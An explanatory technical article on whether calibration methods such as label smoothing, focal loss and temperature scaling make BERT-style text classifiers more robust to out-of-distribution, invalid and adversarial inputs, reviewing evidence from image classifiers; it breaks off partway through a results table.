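# Does better confidence calibration make neural text classifiers more robust to out-of-distribution and invalid inputs?

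## Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and the three calibration methods

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of twenty topics for a news story. Neural classifiers also give a probability for the label they pick, which developers want to use for tasks such as passing doubtful cases to a person. A classifier is calibrated when this probability matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions made at 70% confidence are correct. Robustness is less precisely defined, and concerns how well a classifier handles inputs unlike its training data, such as text from another source, text that an attacker has tampered with, or text that makes no sense. Between 2017 and 2019, several studies of image classifiers reported that better calibrated models also cope better with such inputs, which raises the question of whether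 the same is true for text.

The answer depends on what "robust" means, and the word has at least three uses. It can mean that a classifier still predicts the right label when the input changes, that it lowers its confidence when the input has little information to support a prediction, or only that it is less confident on bad inputs than on good ones. The third is enough for filtering out bad inputs, whatever the absolute confidence levels. A method can achieve one of these without the others.

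### How a classifier arrives at a confidence

Most of the relevant experiments use BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the first of these in *BERT* (2018). It is an encoder, a network that reads a whole text at once and turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers that depends on the words to its left and right. In pre-training, the network learns to fill in hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, an engineer adds a single output layer and trains the result on labelled examples of the task. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated the pre-training with better settings, found that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", and got a stronger model. The base versions of both have about 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Encoders like these are still used where speed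 matters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to such fast classifiers, includes a section on calibrating them.

The output layer produces one raw score per label, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K labels into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose a classifier's logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts entailment, and its confidence (the probability of the predicted label, or maximum softmax probability) is 0.84.

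The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. They sum to one over the K labels for any input. The formula assigns no probability to "none of these", and the confidence can never fall below 1/K, which is a third with three labels and a half with two. A classifier given a string of random words will still return a label and a confidence.

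### Calibration and how to measure it

The modern literature on the subject starts from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(predicted label = true label | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where the probability runs over the joint distribution of inputs and labels. That last clause looks like a technicality, but the argument at the end of this section rests on it.

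No finite test set can check the definition exactly, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual estimate is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (size of bin / number of predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

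Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at a confidence of 0.95 and gets 51 right, which is an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10. It makes the other 40 at a confidence of 0.70 and gets 30 right, which is an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, which some authors write as 8%. The classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. Its average confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.85 and its overall accuracy is 0.81, so comparing the two averages would show a gap of only 0.04. ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel between bins.

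ECE has three limitations. First, a low ECE does not mean that confidence helps to identify mistakes. A classifier that gave all 100 predictions a confidence of 0.81 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help to find the 19 mistakes. Second, ECE depends on the binning. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins, while Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, use 10. Trained networks also tend to put most of their predictions into the highest bins, which then dominate the average, so *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) also reports a version with the same number of predictions in each bin. Third, ECE covers only the confidence in the predicted label. The strictest definition of calibration, which is the focus of *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025),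 requires the whole vector of probabilities to be calibrated, but hardly any of the work on robustness uses it.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. Different kinds of OOD input call for quite different behaviour. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) proposed separating them by dividing the features of a text into semantic features, which carry information about the label, and background features, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. In a shift from film reviews to book reviews, the background changes while the signs of praise and blame stay much the same. This is called domain shift. The task and the labels are unchanged, and every text still has a right answer.

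Their other case is input from classes that the training data did not contain. For example, a dialogue system for booking flights might receive a request for meal vouchers, which is good English but fits none of the system's labels.

Invalid inputs make no sense at all. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, produce them with "destructive transformations". Let f be an ideal labeller that gives each valid input x its correct label. A transformation π is destructive if f(π(x)) is undefined, meaning that no label in the set applies to the result. Shuffling the words of a sentence is the standard example. Gupta and colleagues argue that a shuffled hypothesis in natural language inference is not neutral, even though it neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, because "neutral" is a relation between two sentences and the shuffled string is not a sentence.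 The request for meal vouchers also fits their definition of invalid, but they apply the term to gibberish, and it is used that way here.

Adversarial examples, like invalid inputs, are made by altering a valid text, but they call for the opposite response. The attacker makes a small change that is meant to preserve the meaning, such as replacing "a gripping plot" with "an engrossing plot", and the predicted label flips from positive to negative.

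| Input | Does a right label exist? | Label wanted | Confidence wanted | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | Yes | The right one | In line with accuracy on the new text | Accuracy, ECE |
| Text outside every label | No | None fits | Lower than on familiar text | AUROC |
| Invalid input | No | Unrelated to the label of the original | Near 1/K | Agreement, average confidence |
| Adversarial example | Yes | That of the original | High if right, low if fooled | Attack success rate |

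A well-calibrated classifier need not be less confident on text from a new domain. If a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews classifies 94% of book reviews correctly, its confidence on them should be 94%. Arora and colleagues show this formally by assuming that the background features are independent of both the label and the semantic features. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given the text is then proportional to p(semantic features | label) × p(label), and the background drops out. Even an ideal classifier's confidence would therefore stay the same if only the background changed. This means that confidence should not be expected to show whether a text came from a new source, and its failure to do so is not a sign of poor calibration.

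Agreement, the measure for invalid inputs, is the share of inputs that keep their predicted label after a destructive transformation. Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model has no basis for a prediction once the meaning is gone, so its predictions should be effectively random, with agreement near 33% for three labels and near 50% for two. Lower confidence is a separate requirement, because a classifier could predict labels at random with high confidence, or keep every original label with a confidence of 0.4.

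The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds an alteration that makes the classifier err. Doing well on this measure can conflict with doing well on agreement, because a classifier whose answers hardly depend on its input would be very hard to attack but would score badly on agreement. Gupta and colleagues want language models to resist small changes and to recognise and reject large ones, but a single training method won't necessarily improve both.

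AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score, here mostly the confidence, separates good inputs from bad ones. It is the probability that a random good input scores higher than a random bad one. Suppose three ordinary sentences get confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two shuffled ones get 0.95 and 0.50. Four of the six good-bad pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Squaring all five confidences would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order. It therefore complements ECE, which depends on the confidence values themselves.

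### Why ordinary training produces overconfidence

The standard training loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood. For one example it equals −log p, where log is the natural logarithm and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.9, and it reaches zero only at p = 1. A softmax gives p = 1 only if the gap between the correct logit and the others is infinite. Widening that gap therefore always lowers the loss, even for an example that the network already classifies correctly.

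With unlimited data this would do no harm, because cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that on average it is lowest when the predictions equal the true probabilities. But training sets are finite, and large networks can fit nearly all of their training examples. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network does so, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence, and that it remains confident on new examples, where it is less accurate. In most of the image and document classifiers they tested, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

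Mukhoti and colleagues observed this in an image classifier (a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network). Late in training, the average loss on test images started to rise, entirely because of the images that the network misclassified. For those images, the network was assigning more and more probability to a wrong label. Its weights were also growing, which is the easiest way to scale up all the logits at once.

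Each of the three methods below intervenes in this process at a different point. Label smoothing changes the targets, focal loss changes the weight of each example, and temperature scaling corrects the logits after training.

### Label smoothing

"Hard" targets give the correct label probability 1 and the rest 0. Label smoothing moves a small share α of the probability away from the correct label. It was introduced in 2016 to improve accuracy in image recognition. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) is the usual reference for its effect on calibration.

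Two conventions are in circulation, and they do not agree. Müller and colleagues mix the hard target with the uniform distribution over all K labels:

target = (1 − α) + α/K for the correct label, and α/K for each other label.

With α = 0.1 and three labels this gives 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. Desai and Durrett instead share α among the wrong labels only:

target = 1 − α for the correct label, and α/(K − 1) for each other label,

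which gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Mukhoti and colleagues follow this second convention. The same α therefore means more smoothing in some papers than in others. With two labels the difference is a factor of two (0.95 against 0.9 for the correct label), and with a thousand labels it is negligible. Text tasks tend to have two or three labels, so it is worth checking which formula a study used before comparing values of α.

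Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the best gap between the correct logit and any other is the logarithm of the ratio of their targets. This gap is log(0.933/0.033) = log 28 ≈ 3.33 under the first convention and log(0.9/0.05) = log 18 ≈ 2.89 under the second. With hard targets, the ratio is 1 to 0 and the best gap is infinite. With smoothed targets, the best gap is finite and the same for every wrong label, and the loss rises again if the network overshoots it. Müller and colleagues found that this squeezes the training examples of each class into tight clusters inside the network, at equal distances from the other classes, and erases information about which wrong labels an example resembles.

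A little algebra shows what kind of pressure this is. Under the first convention the smoothed loss equals

(1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × KL(uniform ‖ p) + a constant,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they coincide. Part of the loss thus pulls every prediction towards "all labels equally likely". In the reading of Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, the network learns a softened version of the truth, (1 − α) × true probability + α/K. If an input has a true probability of 0.8 for its best label, with three labels and α = 0.1, a network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would output 0.753.

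That is too low by nearly five points. Smoothing can still improve calibration because real networks are overconfident from overfitting, and its bias towards too little confidence offsets the excess. In an image classifier with 100 classes, Müller and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.150 to 0.024 with α = 0.05. However, the two biases may not be the same size. If a network is already close to calibrated, smoothing can make the ECE worse, as Desai and Durrett found for BERT and RoBERTa on text from the training source.

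### Focal loss

Focal loss also comes from computer vision, where researchers devised it in 2017 for detecting objects. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the network gets the example right:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Again, p is the probability of the correct label, and γ is a number the engineer chooses, often 2 or 3. At γ = 0 the formula is the same as cross-entropy. At γ = 2 an example with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.1² = 0.01. The first example then contributes about 160 times as much loss as the second, compared with about 6.6 times as much under cross-entropy.

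Training follows the slope of the loss, however, and the slope does not shrink by quite the same factor, because the weight itself changes with p. Mukhoti and colleagues work out that the gradient under focal loss is the gradient under cross-entropy times

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

For γ = 2 this comes to about 0.60 at p = 0.5 and 0.03 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.1 it is about 1.22, so a badly misclassified example produces a larger gradient than it would under cross-entropy. Once the network classifies an example correctly and with fairly high confidence, the gradient almost disappears, which removes much of the pressure for the weights to grow. From about γ = 7 on, the gradient is nearly zero by p = 0.5, while the network is still unsure, and training fails.

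Mukhoti and colleagues also offer a more general reading, in which focal loss is cross-entropy with a reward for entropy. The entropy H[p] of a set of probabilities measures how spread out they are: it is zero when one label has everything and greatest when all labels are equal. For a general target distribution q, write the focal loss as −Σ q_k (1 − p_k)^γ log p_k. Bernoulli's inequality states that (1 − p)^γ is at least 1 − γp when γ ≥ 1. Putting this in leaves the cross-entropy plus the term γ Σ q_k p_k log p_k, which is zero or negative. No q_k exceeds 1, so this term is at least γ Σ p_k log p_k, and that is −γH[p]. Since cross-entropy equals KL(q ‖ p) plus the fixed entropy of q, the result is

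focal loss ≥ KL(q ‖ p) − γH[p] + a constant.

A network that minimises the right-hand side keeps its predictions close to the targets while spreading out its probabilities, and a larger γ spreads them out more.

This explanation is limited because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the focal loss, and minimising the loss is not the same as minimising the bound. With hard targets, the derivation also keeps only the entropy term for the correct label. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that with hard targets the focal loss of a single example is still lowest at p = 1. Focal loss therefore still favours an infinite gap, though it pushes towards it more weakly, whereas label smoothing favours a finite one.

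Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, seem to give a cleaner account. If an input occurs 100 times in the training data, 80 times with a positive label and 20 times with a negative one, a proper loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.8. Focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a little over 0.62, so it is not proper, and a network that fits it well will be underconfident on its training data. Networks are usually overconfident on new data, which offsets this underconfidence. They prove that focal loss amounts to a proper loss combined with a fixed transformation that raises confidence, and that with two labels this transformation is very nearly a temperature scaling, with 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85. Using the raw outputs of a network trained with γ = 2 leaves out this transformation, and so softens the probabilities about as much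 as a temperature of 2.75 would.

Focal loss, like label smoothing, counteracts overconfidence and can overcorrect. With γ = 3, Mukhoti and colleagues cut the ECE of their ResNet-50 on 100 classes of images from 17.5% to 5.1%, but the ECE of a small sentiment classifier rose from 7.4% to 16.1%, and its probabilities had to be sharpened afterwards.

Label smoothing and focal loss are similar in form as well as in results. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) average the distances from the highest logit to each of the logits. The KL term in label smoothing is at most this average and at most log K below it, so penalising one is approximately the same as penalising the other. The entropy term in the bound for focal loss corresponds to that KL term with the two distributions swapped. On this view, both losses push all the logits closer together, and minimising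 the penalty alone would give every label a probability of 1/K on every input.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular as a calibration method, starts from a finished classifier and divides all its logits by one positive number T:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. As T grows without limit, all probabilities approach 1/K.

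To fit T, the engineer freezes the network, runs it on labelled examples that it did not train on, stores the logits, and chooses the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on those examples. Suppose there are two labels, the logits always differ by 3, and the predicted label is right 85% of the time. Before scaling, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95. The fitted T lowers it to 0.85, which requires 3/T = log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73, so T ≈ 1.73. In real data, the difference between the logits varies from input to input, so a single T is a compromise. Some researchers, including Mukhoti and colleagues, instead choose the T that gives the lowest ECE.

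Temperature scaling minimises cross-entropy to correct overconfidence that came from minimising cross-entropy in training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) discuss this apparent paradox in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. The common explanation is that a network with millions of parameters can overfit the loss, while a single parameter fitted on held-out examples hardly can, though they note that the full origin of overconfidence is more complicated. They also prove that the loss is convex in 1/T, so any local minimum is a global one. But if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, and the "calibrated" classifier assigns nearly 100% confidence to every prediction. This is a real danger with small held-out sets, and a simple remedy is to forbid values of T below 1.

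Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label. Suppose label a has a higher logit than label b on some input, so z_a > z_b. Since the temperature T is positive, z_a/T > z_b/T, and since the exponential function is increasing, exp(z_a/T) > exp(z_b/T). The softmax divides both by the same positive sum, so p_a > p_b. The labels therefore keep their order, and the top label stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro add that temperature scaling is the only method applying a linear map to the logits that never changes the predicted label.

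The proof made no assumption about where the input came from. It holds for the test set, for book reviews and for shuffled words. Anything that one can compute from predicted labels alone is therefore out of reach for temperature scaling. It cannot raise accuracy on a new domain, and it cannot lower agreement by even a single example, because both the original and its scrambled version keep the labels they had. Nor can it undo the errors in a fixed collection of adversarial examples, although an attack that steers by the confidence might search differently. Of the three meanings of robustness, keeping the right label is simply not on offer. (Ranking is less clear-cut, since with three or more labels a change of T can reorder inputs by confidence even though it never reorders the labels within one input.)

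Mattei and Loureiro show that a higher temperature raises the entropy of the probabilities on any input whose logits are not all equal. At a given temperature, the increase depends only on the logits. Suppose the two-label classifier above receives gibberish and produces a logit gap of 6, for a confidence of 0.998. The temperature of 1.73, which improves calibration on the ordinary text it was fitted on, lowers the confidence on the gibberish only to 0.970.

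### Calibration on one distribution leaves other inputs open

Calibration is defined over a distribution of labelled inputs, so it does not constrain a model's confidence on inputs that have zero probability under that distribution.

Calibration on one distribution does not constrain how a classifier behaves on inputs that the distribution never produces. For example, a sentiment classifier might be perfectly calibrated on ordinary film reviews, which never have their words in alphabetical order. A second classifier could match it on all other inputs but give both labels 50% on every alphabetized review, or label every one positive with 100% confidence. Either version would still be perfectly calibrated on ordinary reviews, because each quantity in the definition is an average over ordinary reviews and none of those has changed. The two versions would have the same ECE, even though the 50%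 version handles the nonsense inputs correctly and the 100% version handles them about as badly as possible. Conversely, a classifier with terrible calibration on ordinary text could be faultless on gibberish.

Good calibration on the original data also guarantees little about text from a new source, even though the new and old texts may overlap, because calibration is an average over inputs. Suppose a classifier always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 90% of short reviews and 70% of long ones. If half of the reviews are short, it is right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated. On a website where all reviews are long, it is overconfident by ten percentage points, though the classifier has not changed. Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

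Invalid inputs raise a further problem because they have no true label. Calibration compares confidence with how often the predicted label is correct, which is undefined for a shuffled sentence. If every prediction on such inputs were counted as wrong, accuracy would be zero, but a two-label classifier's confidence cannot go below one half, so its calibration error would be at least 0.5. Ordinary calibration is therefore impossible on these inputs. Gupta and colleagues' requirement that classifiers give them random labels with confidence near 1/K is sensible, but it is an additional requirement that calibration on valid text does not imply.

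Calibration methods may still help with unfamiliar inputs. Unlike the classifier in the thought experiment, a real network processes every input with the same weights, so a change in training that alters its outputs on valid text will generally alter its outputs on other text too. Label smoothing and focal loss might lead a network to rely on different features, or keep its logits small on all inputs. Whether this helps is an empirical question. If it does, the benefit would come from how the training generalises, and the low ECE would be a by-product of the same training, not the cause of the benefit.

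Evidence from outside language processing gives little reason to assume that better calibration improves robustness to OOD inputs. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared uncertainty estimates from several kinds of binary classifier. All were reasonably well calibrated on most test points, but not in the sparse tails of the data, unless a model's extrapolation happened to match the true frequencies. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports, from three prediction tasks, that corrections fitted to familiar data can make uncertainty estimates on OOD data worse than no correction. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes experiments in which ECE rises steadily as inputs become more corrupted. By contrast, Mukhoti and colleagues conjecture, based on tests with images, that focal loss restrains the weights and so helps a network learn representations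 that are more robust on OOD data.

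## Image classifiers: the evidence that calibration and robustness go together

The hope that calibration would help with invalid text came from computer vision. Gupta and colleagues cite three studies in support, mostly on images. One uses confidence to detect errors and out-of-distribution inputs, another trains networks on blended images, and the third pre-trains them on other data. None of them changed a network's calibration while leaving the rest of the network alone, so none tested whether better calibration itself causes robustness.

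### Confidence as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether the maximum softmax probability alone could pick out images that a classifier gets wrong and images from another source. They trained ordinary networks without calibrating them and used this probability as the confidence score for each test image. Confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. When they added photographs of scenes from a different collection, confidence separated the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images from the scenes with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.91, respectively.

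*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls their score a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. However, methods such as ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), improved on it.

The confidence values were poor. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. It usually gave real digits an even higher confidence, though, so its AUROC for telling digits from noise was still 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that softmax probabilities are "not directly useful as confidence estimates" but still work for detection. Their paper shows that confidence can rank inputs well without being calibrated, but it doesn't compare better and worse calibrated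 networks, so it provides no evidence that calibration improves the ranking.

They also tested text models. A sentiment classifier trained on amateur film reviews ranked such reviews above product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95, and above snippets from professional critics with 0.94. A topic classifier trained on 15 newsgroups did less well against five held-out newsgroups (0.75). A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text barely separated it from blog posts (0.61), which are similar in style.

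There are two problems with reading the sentiment result as robustness. First, product reviews are a domain shift, so each still has a correct label, and Hendrycks and Gimpel don't report how often the classifier predicted it. Its average confidence of 62% on them may have been appropriate or much too low. Second, the classifier averaged the word vectors in a review, which ignores word order, so shuffling the words would not have changed the label or the confidence.

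### Blended images and pre-training

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels. An image made of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The targets are soft, as in label smoothing, but mixup also changes the inputs. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan et al., 2019) reported better calibration on images and better uncertainty estimates on OOD data. It also included results on text.

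Mixup can improve calibration substantially. In a later comparison of methods on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE of a wide residual network (a standard type of image classifier) from 6.1% to 1.7%. But the better calibration may not be what improves behaviour on OOD data. Mixup trains the network on many images unlike any in the original dataset, with targets that call for moderate confidence, and this alone could explain the lower confidence on strange images.

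*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) compared networks that start from pre-trained weights with networks trained from scratch. Pre-training greatly improved robustness to adversarial examples, wrongly labelled training data and unbalanced classes, as well as OOD detection and calibration. Including adversarial examples in the pre-training raised accuracy under attack to about ten percentage points above the previous best.

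Calibration is one of several outcomes here, and pre-training improved all of them, so they would go together even if none influenced the others. The result is also of little use to someone who wants to calibrate BERT or RoBERTa, because those models are already pre-trained and have whatever robustness pre-training gives them before anyone applies label smoothing or temperature scaling.

### Images that are easy to attack

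Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) link calibration to adversarial examples more directly in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. For each test image, they searched for the smallest pixel change that would alter the network's prediction, and used the size of that change to measure the image's robustness. They then sorted the images by robustness into ten equal groups and computed accuracy, confidence and ECE for each group.

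They did this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The excess was generally greater for images whose classification a small change could flip, while the ECE of the most robust images was close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception because its most easily attacked images were fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that more training data and less overfitting may explain this.

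The proposed explanation is geometric. If a tiny change to an image flips its predicted label, the image lies close to the boundary between two classes. A network should have low confidence there, but ordinary networks have high confidence.

However, this compares images within one network, and it doesn't carry over to comparisons between networks. In the same paper, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a CIFAR-10 network from 2.5% to 0.8%, but the network was no harder to fool because temperature scaling never changes a predicted label.

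Qin and colleagues used their finding to improve calibration. Their method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), divides the training images into ten groups by how easily an attack flips them, and gives each group its own amount of smoothing. After each pass through the data, the target for the correct label in a group changes according to

new target = old target − η × (confidence − accuracy),

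where η is a step size and the bracket comes from validation images of similar robustness. If those have a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and η is 0.1, a target of 1 drops to 0.99. The drops continue for as long as the group remains overconfident. The method trains on clean images only, and the attacks serve to sort them.

AR-AdaLS had an ECE of 0.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5% for ordinary training and 1.1% for uniform label smoothing. The difference was greater on CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies of the test images damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and the like. On those images, with a smaller network, AR-AdaLS had an ECE of 6.4%, compared with 16.7% for ordinary training and 10.1% for label smoothing.

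This paper uses information about robustness to improve calibration, setting the network's confidence partly by how easy each image is to attack. It doesn't test whether the resulting network resists attacks any better, and the method isn't designed to achieve that.

Qin and colleagues also tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 could separate its images from those of CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. The AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.885 for AR-AdaLS, 0.832 for label smoothing and 0.821 for mixup. AR-AdaLS also had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, as expected if calibration and robustness go together. But mixup was better calibrated than label smoothing (an ECE of 0.8% against 1.1%) and had a slightly lower AUROC. They report no AUROC for ordinary training, so we can't tell whether any of the methods improved on it.

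### Adversarial training and overconfidence

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which means attacking the network while it learns and adding the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained with conventionally trained networks of the same architectures, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

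They define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. By this measure, the hardened networks were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. The difference was largest under a white-box attack, which uses the network's own gradients. Under this attack, conventional networks tended to be more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones, while the hardened networks' confidence still distinguished right predictions from wrong ones.

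The adversarially trained networks were less confident in general, so their lower confidence on errors does not by itself show better calibration. On clean images, their confidence was about as useful for detecting mistakes as that of conventional networks. Grabinski and colleagues found the same for common corruptions and for an attack that makes random changes without using gradients. They suspect that adversarial training overfits to the kind of attack it uses. They conclude that adversarially trained networks are less overconfident, but not better calibrated in general.

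They report a mean calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for conventional networks and 0.19 for hardened ones. These cannot be ECE values in the usual sense, because a network that is right on nine images out of ten and nearly always confident can hardly be off by more than about 0.1. The comparison of confidence on errors is easier to interpret, but it also has a confounder, since some of the hardened networks, but none of their conventional counterparts, had used extra training data.

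As in the work of Qin and colleagues, the models here were trained to resist attack, and the change in their confidence was a side effect. Not every defence improves calibration, however. Qin and colleagues also tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which adds altered images with softened labels to the training data, and it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 from 6.1% to 8.0%.

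### Label smoothing as a defence

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) makes a stronger claim, that label smoothing itself protects against adversarial attacks. Shafahi and colleagues observed that adversarial training makes a network's logits smaller. They proposed getting the same effect with less computation, either by smoothing the labels or by adding a penalty on large logits to the loss.

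Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, take over a linear approximation from that work to explain why this might help. Let m be the gap between the logit of the correct label and that of a rival, and suppose that the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. For small changes, the most damaging one lowers m by ε × s, where s is the sum of the absolute slopes of m with respect to the pixels. The label therefore flips once

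ε ≥ m / s.

Label smoothing makes the slopes gentler, which lowers s and makes an attack harder, but it also shrinks the gap m, which makes an attack easier. Suppose m = 6 and s = 300, so that a change of 0.02 per pixel is enough to change the prediction. If smoothing halves both numbers, the attacker still needs 0.02. The network becomes more robust only if s falls by a larger factor than m. With m = 3 and s = 100, for example, the attacker needs 0.03. A temperature divides both by T, so it doesn't change their ratio. Goibert and Dohmatob write the condition with 1 in place of m, so their argument accounts for the gentler slopes but not the smaller gap.

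Smoothing produced large improvements in some tests. With α = 0.4, a residual network on CIFAR-10 kept 38.9% accuracy against a one-step attack, compared with 9.0% for ordinary training. Against an attack that takes many small steps, the figures were 23.0% and 0.3%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. But against DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest class boundary, smoothing raised accuracy only from 3.6% to 5.7%, and on a small network for reading house numbers, accuracy fell from 3.1% to 0.7%. According to a footnote, another attack would have broken the larger models if it had run for more iterations.

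In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether the protection was real. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing (α = 0.9) and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps to raise the loss while changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The network kept about 75% accuracy, compared with 51% for an adversarially trained network and none for an ordinarily trained one. They then tried stronger attacks, which start from several different points, aim at different wrong labels, or adapt their step size.

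| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing, accuracy | Adversarial training, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Restarts aimed at different wrong labels | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Adaptive step size | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| Restarts from varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

The attacker needs no access to the smoothed network to make the examples in the last row, yet they fooled it more than nine times out of ten. Adversarial examples therefore existed within the permitted limit, and standard PGD had failed to find them. Fu and colleagues call the robustness "incomplete" because smoothing changes the gradients so that the search gets stuck. Attacks on text face the same difficulty. Fu and colleagues still consider smoothing worth using when a defence must be quick and need little computation, even if it is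 weak.

Their settings also undermine the case for a link with calibration. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the target for the correct label is only 0.19. The logits Fu and colleagues report for this network range from −0.08 to 0.7, which implies a confidence of at most about 0.2. The network was right on 95% of clean images, so its calibration error must have been around 0.75, far worse than an ordinary network's. Smoothing also had to be much heavier than calibration requires before it seemed to protect these networks. The apparent defence became substantial only above α = 0.3, whereas Müller and colleagues had calibrated their network on 100 classes with α = 0.05.

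### Confidence on corrupted images

Corrupted images are a fairer test of calibration, because blur or noise doesn't change the correct label and ECE can still be measured. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large benchmark of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measuring how the accuracy and calibration of many methods change as the data shift away from the training set. According to Qin and colleagues' summary, better uncertainty estimates on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best.

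The experiments of Qin and colleagues on CIFAR-100 put numbers on this for temperature scaling and label smoothing.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.2% | 52.0% | 6.1% | 18.2% |
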